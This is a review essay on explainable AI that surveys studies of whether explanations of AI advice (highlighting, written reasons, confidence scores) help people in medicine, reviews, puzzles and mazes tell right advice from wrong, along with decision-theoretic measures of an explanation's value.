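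Leaving something out is different from saying something false, which makes the paradox weaker. "The classifier relied mainly on the border" omits nearly everything about the classifier, but it may still be true and may be all the doctor needs. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, imagine that Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she has just been in Rome. Bob can work out that it was sunny and that she spent time outdoors. Her answer would be poor if he already knew about the trip, or knew that it had rained in Rome all week.

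Afroogh and colleagues have a second, more formal argument, which resembles Durán and Pozzi's worry about algorithms that check algorithms. If a stand-in matches the system completely, they argue, people could understand the system all along and didn't need the stand-in. If the match is incomplete, people need a third model to explain how the stand-in relates to the system, then a fourth, and so on. Neither half is convincing. A good stand-in might be how people came to understand the system, and tests can show where an incomplete one is accurate without a third model.

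An explanation can also be both plausible and faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in a small sample, with a language model judging plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using language models to put technical explanations into plain words, which amounts to Herman's second step. They want the result checked, because the translation can drop causes or invent them.

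Still, an explanation can be true and simple without being useful. Afroogh and colleagues mention radiologists who have found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A high-quality display that highlights that lesion could be perfectly faithful, but it doesn't help them decide.

### What an explanation adds to a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose that researchers state the decision first. This requires a list of possible actions, the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. For the doctor, the actions are biopsy and no biopsy, and the states are melanoma and harmless.

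Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each state and always picks the best action. If this reasoner sees evidence V, the expected payoff is

R(V) = average over v of [the highest expected payoff u(a, s) that any action a offers, given V = v].

R(∅) is the payoff without any evidence about the individual case. R(X) is the payoff with all the facts of the case, and R(H) is the payoff for a reasoner who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation. Three quantities follow:

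theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H)

behavioural value = people's payoff with the explanation − their payoff without it.

The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain from studying the case. The human-complementary value is the part of the available payoff that people's own decisions don't capture. The behavioural value is what people actually gain. Researchers measure it by giving the explanation to a random half of them.

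Suppose a clinic sees 100 moles, and the only useful facts are whether the border is regular and whether the mole has grown. Each correct decision earns one point.

| Border | Growth | Moles | Melanomas | Best action | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | No | 40 | 2 | No biopsy | 38 |
| Regular | Yes | 20 | 14 | Biopsy | 14 |
| Irregular | No | 20 | 6 | No biopsy | 14 |
| Irregular | Yes | 20 | 18 | Biopsy | 18 |
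| Total | | 100 | 40 | | 84 |

An ideal reasoner who knows nothing about the individual moles orders no biopsies and is right 60 times. One who knows both facts about each mole is right 84 times, so the theoretic value is 24 points. Suppose the doctor sees the classifier's output but goes by the border alone. She orders biopsies for the 40 moles with irregular borders, of which 24 are melanomas, and none for the 60 with regular borders, of which 44 are harmless, so she is right 68 times. An ideal reasoner who saw only her decisions could do no better than copy them, so R(H) is also 68 and the human-complementary value is 84 − 68 = 16 points.

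Now the classifier also gives a reason for its output, such as that the mole has grown since last year. If doctors who see such reasons get 74 moles right, the behavioural value is 6 points. That modest share of the 16 available points suggests that a better explanation or some training could achieve more. For an expert who already got 83 right, no explanation could add more than about a point, so we would learn little about the explanation from an experiment that found no effect.

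Guo and colleagues analyzed a real example with chest X-rays, in which the state was heart disease and the action was a biopsy. An ideal reasoner would do about 25% better with the facts of the case than with no evidence. Similar cases gave more information about the disease than highlighting did, but each kind of explanation alone gave much less than the X-ray and record.

### Why a redundant explanation can still help

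The ideal reasoner gains nothing at all from the classifier's reason. Most explanations are the result of a calculation on the facts of the case and the system's output. Someone who has both could do the calculation herself, so the result can't change how likely she thinks melanoma is:

P(melanoma | facts, output, explanation) = P(melanoma | facts, output).

The reasoner's best action and payoff stay the same. Guo and colleagues derive this from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing evidence cannot make it more informative. The classifier's output is also redundant if the reasoner has everything the classifier used.

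No doctor is like the ideal reasoner, who already knows how often every combination of features goes with melanoma. The classifier had to learn this from thousands of photographs. A doctor could also learn a great deal from earlier photographs with confirmed diagnoses, while the ideal reasoner would learn nothing from them. The result also requires the doctor to have the same facts as the classifier. If the classifier used a blood test that she has not seen, an explanation that mentions it gives her new evidence.

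Guo and colleagues argue that a redundant explanation can help two kinds of imperfect reasoner. One perceives the facts imperfectly, like the doctor who overlooked the growth in the patient's record, and the explanation makes the relevant fact easier to use. The other draws the right conclusions but chooses carelessly, perhaps because the waiting room is full, and the explanation makes it easier to see whether the output is probably right. Being told that borders or growth mattered doesn't help a person who has no idea how they relate to melanoma. To help him, an explanation would have to show directly how likely the output was to be correct.

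Guo and colleagues applied their measures to Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews. Compared with seeing the system's output alone, highlighting raised accuracy by 10 points, similar examples by 8, and highlighting words at random by 7. Random highlighting reveals nothing about the system or the review, so it probably just made people follow a system that was much better than they were. This counts as a benefit under the behavioural value, though the same display could have done harm with a worse system.

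In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation raised or lowered their accuracy by at most 2 points. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They say their method would have predicted the failure, but they made that claim after the results were known. They also acknowledge that an explanation that adds little information can still help people use the facts in front of them.

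The method also needs a payoff, which can leave out something that matters. A reader of Jessica Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagines an automated counsellor that advises a student against physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol in protest, and by the counsellor's measure they would have chosen badly. Hullman agrees that a full theory should cover cases where the stated decision problem is wrong.

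### Explanations for purposes other than trust

A confidence score is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by calibrated trust alone. If diagnoses scored at 70% are right 70% of the time, and the doctor believes the scores, her trust is calibrated in every case, though she is given no reasons for the diagnoses. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such scores as explanations, even though the scores inform people so directly. Jacovi and Goldberg's display of words and punctuation calibrates trust equally well because it is in effect a confidence score, but it misrepresents the system.

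Two diagnoses with the same score can also call for different responses. The doctor should take another photograph if the diagnosis is uncertain because the photograph is blurred, and order a biopsy if it is uncertain because the border is ambiguous. She can use the score to decide how much to trust each diagnosis, but she needs to know the reason for the uncertainty to decide what to do about it.

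People also want explanations for reasons other than deciding whether to trust something. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists five uses of human explanations: improving one's own understanding, checking someone else's, correcting someone else's, assigning blame, and persuading. Calibrated trust mainly concerns checking someone else's understanding.

A developer debugging the mole classifier already knows that it makes mistakes and wants to find their cause. Guo and colleagues treat this as a decision too, in which the action is the repaired model and the payoff is its accuracy on new cases. They also treat auditing as a decision, in which an investigator uses features from inside a language model to judge whether it learned from toxic comments. Showing the investigator five features improved these judgments by 4 points, though the investigator in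 their test was itself a language model. Afroogh and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that explanation methods are useful for debugging.

A rejected loan applicant may need an explanation to contest the decision. If the bank's system used an income of £30,000 when she earns £45,000, she needs to know that. Even if her trust were perfectly calibrated, because she knew the system was right about 95% of applicants, she would have no way to show that she was one of the other 5%. A plausible but unfaithful reason would be worse than none, since she might spend months disputing a figure that made no difference. Even an applicant who was correctly refused might want to know what to change before applying again, although Afroogh and colleagues say that a perfectly accurate system would need no explanation.

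Someone who wants to learn about the world from a system needs a faithful explanation and also evidence that the model is right about the world. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanations describe the model, which may not reflect how the world works. A model that predicts loan defaults might use age only to correct for age's influence on other factors. Highlighting would then show age as important even though it has no connection with default. Similarly, a doctor who sees that the classifier relies on an unfamiliar pattern has a hypothesis about melanoma, but would need other evidence to confirm it.

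Accountability often begins after a decision has been made. A hospital investigating a missed melanoma wants to know whether the classifier misread the border, the photograph was poor or the doctor ignored a warning. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention accountability as a use of explanations, along with auditing and contesting decisions, but add that written explanations alone are not enough when a system acts on its own and the stakes are high.

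### Whether calibrated trust is a mistaken aim

Afroogh and colleagues list five false assumptions behind research on explanations, and the fifth is that explanations can calibrate users' trust. They trace the field's emphasis on trust to a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, began in 2016. Their main evidence is experiments suggesting that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not evaluate its content. They want qualified experts to test and certify systems instead, so that users can rely on the certificate.

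Afroogh and colleagues object to explanations as a means of calibrating trust, but they still treat calibrated trust as a worthwhile aim. They go on to describe what real calibration would take, such as making users consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it. Their argument also covers only explanations produced after the fact for end users, not systems simple enough to understand directly.

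This view is too strong as a claim about what explanations can do. Experiments in which explanations made people rely on wrong outputs show that explanations often fail and that nobody should assume they work. But in a small experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, highlighting the snow did lower trust in a bad classifier. Certification is also limited, because a certificate describes the system in general, while the doctor has to decide about one mole.

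Defenders of calibration can therefore accept that it is not the only test and still hold that it is necessary wherever someone has to decide whether to rely on a system. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* takes a similar position, holding that trust is desirable only when warranted and that calibrating it is critical to using a system properly. It applies the same standard to explanations, which also come from algorithms, and asks developers to state where an explanation can and cannot be trusted. On this view, calibration requires faithfulness, because a doctor who trusts an explanation too much will probably misjudge the diagnosis as well.

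Showing that an explanation is faithful to the system cannot replace testing whether it calibrates trust. A display may show truthfully that the classifier used the border and still make the doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis, if she takes attention to the border as proof of skill. Measuring whether decisions improve cannot replace the test either, because average accuracy can rise even as users get worse at telling the system's correct outputs from its wrong ones.

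A supporter of the decision view might answer that trust only has to be accurate enough for the decision being made. Suppose a doctor will cancel a biopsy for a frail patient of 85 if a diagnosis of "harmless" is at least 90% likely to be right, but for a healthy patient of 30 only if it is at least 99% likely. If the true figure is 95% and she believes it is 98%, she makes the right choice for both. But she would wrongly cancel the biopsy of a patient whose threshold is 97%. Guo and colleagues recognise that doctors weigh a missed disease differently for younger and older patients, and when the right payoff is unclear, they compare explanations across all possible thresholds. An explanation meant for all the doctor's patients has to lead her to the right choice at every threshold, which is very hard unless her trust in each diagnosis is close to its real chance of being right.

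## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

An explanation helps a doctor tell right diagnoses from wrong ones only if it makes her more selective about which ones she follows. Researchers have looked for this effect for more than twenty years. They mostly find that explanations make people follow advice more often or feel surer of their answers, and only sometimes make them more selective.

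### Experiments from 2003 and 2021

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its verdict on each slide. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, whether or not this was warranted. This is to be expected, because explaining why an aid makes mistakes in general makes them seem excusable without showing which verdicts are wrong.

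By 2021 many experiments had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed that in all the experiments they examined, the system was much more accurate than the people using it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. Any explanation that persuaded people to follow the system without thinking would therefore have seemed to improve their decisions.

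Bansal and colleagues therefore used systems that were about as accurate as their participants. People judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions. The system was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. One group saw the system's answer with a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation of that answer, of the two most likely answers, or of the top answer with the second added only when the system was unsure. The explanations for the reviews were words highlighted by LIME or, in one version, phrases chosen by one of the researchers. People wrote the explanations for the LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 members, who learned after every decision whether they had been right.

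None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing people the system's answer and its confidence score. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the answer and confidence score, and 88% when highlighting also explained the answer. Explaining the system's answer tended to help people when the answer was right, but on beer reviews and LSAT questions it made them do worse when the answer was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. On book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% even when the answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the system's mistakes about books for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

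The confidence score was also hard to improve on. In each set of reviews, seven of the system's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews about which it was less confident, so people who looked only at the score already knew where to be careful. Arguing for the second answer in those 25 cases made people agree with the system less, but the system was right in 18 of them, so doubting it in all of them could do as much harm as good.

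Participants nevertheless liked the explanations. On the LSAT questions, 63% of those who saw explanations that varied with the system's confidence said its help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score.

### Visual puzzles and law school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it explains. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each asking them to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. The students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing a system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a few lines written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the puzzle had affected a different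 model's output.

| | Alone | After the answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the system's answer made students more accurate without making them more confident. The explanation then raised only their confidence. Cohen and colleagues also analyzed the system's right and wrong answers separately. When the system was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the system was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. So the explanation did not make students any better at telling which of the system's answers to accept.

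This design may understate the effect of explanations, because the students had already committed to an answer twice before they saw an explanation. Students who were most confident in their first answers adopted a conflicting answer from the system 35.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the least confident students.

In two further experiments, separate groups of 20 students each saw one kind of support from the start. One experiment used the visual puzzles and had 100 participants, and the other used LSAT questions and had 80. The researchers gave each participant ten problems, chosen so that the system was right on six and wrong on four. Someone who always followed it would score 60%.

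| Task | Support | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Answer and experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
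| LSAT | Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, unaided students were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with the system's help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between them. Students made 13 recoveries in 80 chances with written explanations and 30 in 80 with probabilities, but the difference in recovery across the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The groups also saw different puzzles and answers from different models, so the probabilities may not have caused the difference.

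The probabilities did contain information that students failed to use. Cohen and colleagues calculated how often a simple rule would have been right if it had made the final choice. The rule takes the system's answer when its most likely option leads the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. For students who had seen the probabilities, the rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students themselves.

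The LSAT result is the best evidence here that an explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong. Students who read the system's explanations agreed with more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones. They were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, and were the only group to beat the system's own accuracy of 60%. The evidence on recovery is less clear, because the paper reports the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Even these students left more than half of the system's mistakes uncorrected.

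Cohen and colleagues think that written arguments suit written problems, perhaps because the reader can check one against the other. The researchers also asked the model, ChatGPT-5, to comment on each of the four options, which gave readers something to compare. But the experts' explanations, from Bansal and colleagues, were also in plain English and helped less. The probabilities may have failed on the LSAT because the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Since the two experiments used different models and tasks, we can't tell from them which of these differences mattered.

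### Neutral and persuasive explanations

A language model can write an equally fluent case for almost any answer, so a more persuasive case may do more harm. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this on 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a pupil would pass a class. The language model GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time. Participants saw the prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

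Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). People followed the model significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only its predictions. The increase was slightly smaller and not quite significant for the somewhat persuasive version, and smaller still for the extreme version, whose exaggerated language may have put readers off.

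If a model is right 70% of the time, people's accuracy should rise by 0.4 percentage points for each point by which they follow it more often, unless their discernment falls. Marusich and colleagues therefore separated right predictions from wrong ones and found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. This suggests weaker discernment, but they had not planned the analysis in advance and report no significance test for it. Even if discernment held steady, following the model 5 points more often would raise accuracy by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could miss.

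Fewer participants beat the model's accuracy when the explanation was persuasive. The share was 22.5% with the somewhat persuasive version and 23.8% with the extreme one, compared with 30.0% for predictions alone and 31.2% for neutral explanations. These differences could be due to chance. The extreme version slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared.

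Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people how likely language models' answers were to be right. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express how unsure the model was, as a confidence score would, people's confidence moved closer to the model's own, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

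### Members of the public judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four kinds of support on the doctor's task, but with untrained people. They asked 623 members of the public to decide whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the classifier was wrong about two of them. Everyone who had the classifier's help was more accurate on average than when deciding alone, by the following number of percentage points.

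| Support | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Highlighting | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result, but only because the classifier was usually right. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they raised the result by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the classifier was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than bare diagnoses for any classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time. People's ability to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones hardly changed; they mainly became more willing to follow the classifier. Xu and colleagues found that the extra harm from wrong diagnoses was statistically significant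 (p = 0.035).

The written explanations were unlikely to expose a mistake. The classifier made the diagnosis, and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. This was plausible from the photograph, and an untrained person had no way to know that some harmless moles look like this. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the classifier was right, people did better with written explanations than with highlighting or similar cases, most noticeably where the dermatologists had rated the explanation poor. People seem to have responded more to the presence of a written reason than to its quality.

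### Doctors who saw explanations

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without the system, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the system's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians from bad explanations.

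Low starting accuracy is another explanation, because a physician who would have been right about one case in nine has very little accuracy to lose when the system is wrong. Xu and colleagues partly address this by giving the same task to 320 medical students, more of whom were "deferential" (p = 0.037). But they count a participant as deferential if she was right only in cases where the system was also right. A student who rejected the system's wrong diagnosis and typed a different wrong one would also count as deferential. Less knowledgeable people will do this more often, so the measure partly reflects their knowledge.

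Written explanations helped the physicians least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points, 8.1 fewer than the prediction alone did. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, therefore reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). The physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with written explanations than without any help.

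The physicians' resistance to bad advice may also depend on when they saw it. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were right only when the system was right rose by 19 points when the system's answer came first, the largest rise for any kind of support. But the order did not significantly affect final accuracy for either physicians or the public.

Other experiments with specialists have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations modelled on the features that dermatologists look for did not make clinicians more accurate, but did increase their trust in the system and in their own diagnoses, compared with support without explanations. An eye-tracking study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, reports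 an improvement in accuracy too.

Radiologists seem to benefit more clearly. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lesions. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on diseased and healthy patients, was 83.8% for those who saw explanations and 79.1% for those who saw only the system's output (p = 0.010). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain must have come from healthy patients, whom radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the time with explanations and 68% without. Persuasion alone cannot easily explain this gain unless the system was much better than the radiologists at clearing healthy patients.

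Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who read a diagnosis with little or no reasoning (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues take this to mean that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. But asking for reasoning also raised GPT-4's own accuracy from 75% to 80%, so some of the gain could reflect better advice. The difference was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background.

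Length alone did not make explanations more helpful. A third format, which listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, was about 209 words long, compared with 189 for the step-by-step reasoning. It improved on working alone by 2.5 points, which was not significant. In this format, GPT-4's preferred diagnosis was right in only 65% of cases.

### Clinicians who reject too much advice

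The main danger for the public in these experiments is following bad advice, but for clinicians it may be ignoring good advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 people to look for bleeding in the brain on 50 head scans. They read each scan in three separate sessions, once with no advice, once with a system's verdict, and once with a verdict and marks on the scan. Rejecting correct advice hurt their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. The marks reduced this underreliance and improved accuracy, particularly in difficult cases where there was bleeding.

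*The Lancet Digital Health* published what appears to be the same experiment in 2026. According to a summary by Yesil (2026), *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, 50 of the participants were expert radiologists and 75 were novices, and the advice was right 80% of the time. Compared with no advice, correct advice with marks raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84%. That increase includes the benefit of being given the right answer, so it doesn't measure how much the marks added. It also doesn't measure their effect when the advice was wrong.

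The system's accuracy also helps explain why underreliance did more harm than overreliance. With 40 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the right ones makes four errors, as many as a reader who accepts 40% of the wrong ones. With a less accurate system, overreliance would do relatively more harm.

*Calibrating Reliance* found the same problem among more than 300 medical professionals, who made their own diagnoses from sources such as knee scans and heart traces before seeing a system's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 points on average. Appropriate reliance was well below 50%, and ignoring the advice was the more common fault.

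*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested only correct advice. Its positive result therefore doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians notice mistakes, since an explanation that only made them more willing to follow a good system would also help them. To test whether explanations help people notice mistakes, researchers have to include wrong advice.

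### What reviews of many experiments add

Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues that found no overall improvement in people's decisions when explanations were added to a system's predictions. Most of the individual experiments on accuracy agree, but an average over all of a system's outputs can hide a gain in accuracy when the system is right and a loss when it is wrong.

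*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In one of the seven, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. These results don't show whether the clinicians trusted the right outputs more than the wrong ones.

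Newer reviews focus on how well clinicians and systems perform together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with a language model did not always do better than the model alone, but described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. They recommend larger trials in clinical practice that measure errors and safety, with displays that show uncertainty and help clinicians verify what the model writes.

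*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, whose abstract Richard Fitton posted to a health forum, likewise reports that clinicians and systems rarely combine all of their strengths. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the system's output together than when they had to make a judgment first. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' advice that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the system's. Both could be right if seeing the output early makes clinicians defer more, because deferring to an accurate system raises average accuracy but also lets more of its mistakes through.

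### Consistent findings and small samples

The most consistent finding, across beer reviews, visual puzzles and skin diseases, is that people gain more from a system's output than from the explanation added to it. Explanations also tend to raise confidence or reliance more consistently than they improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. But the increase in reliance on GPT-4o tapered off when its explanations were extremely persuasive, and explanations helped participants resist wrong answers about book reviews.

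The effect on discernment varies much more. Written explanations probably helped students on LSAT questions but not on visual puzzles. Marks or highlighting seem to help radiologists, while highlighting did little for members of the public looking at moles. The effect also depends on which mistake a person usually makes, because becoming more willing to follow a system helps a radiologist who rejects too much good advice but harms a patient who already believes everything on the screen.

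Some of this variation may be due to chance, because discernment depends on how people respond to wrong advice, and many experiments contain little of it. The table gives the approximate number of decisions about wrong advice for each kind of support.

| Experiment | People | Wrong outputs each person saw | Decisions on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles or LSAT | 20 | 4 | 80 |
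| Xu and colleagues, public | 156 | 2 | 310 |
| Marusich and colleagues | 80 | 6 | 480 |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues | 125 | 10 | 1,250 |

If an explanation raised recovery from 30% to 40%, a valuable improvement, researchers comparing two groups would need about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In practice they would need more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues are much too small to detect an effect of that size. Their LSAT result reached significance because the difference in accuracy was very large, but small experiments that find large effects often overstate them. The LSAT result needs to be replicated with several hundred people before anyone concludes that written explanations help with verbal problems in general.

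Clinical experiments are often even smaller, because specialists are hard to recruit. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* tested explanations on ten sonographers who estimated fetal age from scans. The model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. But with ten people, one or two who respond unusually to an explanation can change the average, so an experiment this small can't settle whether explanations help sonographers tell good estimates from bad ones.

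## What makes an explanation checkable, and whether checking calibrates trust

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice only if something in it looks different when the advice is wrong and they read it closely enough to notice. Researchers disagree about why people often fail to notice.

### Two accounts of overreliance

On one account, people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A doctor who sees a mole classifier give a reason for its diagnosis assumes the system is good and barely considers what the reason says. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) defend a rival account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, on which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. The doctor may know that the reason could be bad but still follow the diagnosis, because following it takes no effort and checking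 it would take minutes she doesn't have.

If the mere presence of an explanation causes overreliance, people should follow wrong advice more often whatever the explanation contains, and making it easier to read should change little. Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews fits this prediction, since random highlighting helped people almost as much as real highlighting. If overreliance depends on effort instead, the effect of an explanation should depend on how much work it saves. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task takes to do should not change overreliance. Overreliance should fall when the task is hard and the explanation is quick to check, and when a right answer is worth more.

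Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit because they used tasks in which explanations saved little work. For example, reading an argument for an answer to a question about a text takes about as much effort as answering the question.

### Five experiments with mazes

To test the effort account, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed people mazes with four exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error without solving the maze.

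| What varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | Highlighting reduced overreliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| Highlighted path, or the same path in words | 340 | Less overreliance with highlighting |
| How obvious the display made an error | 286 | Less overreliance when errors were more obvious |
| Reward of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger reward |
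| How much money an explanation was worth to people | 76 | Worth more in harder mazes and when easier to read |

The numbers add up to more than the 731 people who took part, because the researchers used some groups in several comparisons.

Most of these results fit the effort account. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but tracing a highlighted path through it does not. Highlighting also made people more accurate in large mazes, so they had not just become suspicious of every suggestion. The researchers also expected highlighting to help in medium-sized mazes, but that prediction failed.

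The results for written paths count against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people accept more suggestions. A list such as "left, up, right" contains the same information as a highlighted path but is much more tedious to follow. If mere presence were enough, people who saw these lists should have accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw no explanation, but they accepted them about as often. However, this was an exploratory analysis, and the experiment was unlikely to show an effect of mere presence. The researchers wanted to keep trust from influencing the results, so they stressed that participants could reject the system's suggestions, and participants had already seen it make mistakes in training. A list of directions is also less impressive than a paragraph of medical prose.

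The display that made errors most obvious turned the path blue once it had crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this display, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate of following wrong suggestions could still be as high as 7%. Real systems can seldom offer this kind of help, because a program that could detect that its path had crossed a wall could reject that exit instead of suggesting it.

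Both accounts could be true of the same person. Someone who decides that checking isn't worth the effort still has to decide whether to follow the advice, and being given a reason may persuade them to follow it. That would explain why highlighting reduced overreliance in large mazes, while written reasons increased it among members of the public who were judging moles and had no way to check the reasons.

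### Whether an explanation verifies the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld count decisions as improved only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

One of their examples is a system that answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The user can check the answer by reading that sentence. In another example, a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may well have produced the output, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To find this out, the user has to read the whole review, which is the task she wanted help with.

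An explanation that lets people verify a system's answer can make even an inaccurate system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that chooses among 1,000 labels for a picture and is right 10% of the time, with explanations that always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the right labels and work out the rest herself, reaching 10% + 90% × 80% = 82% accuracy. Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

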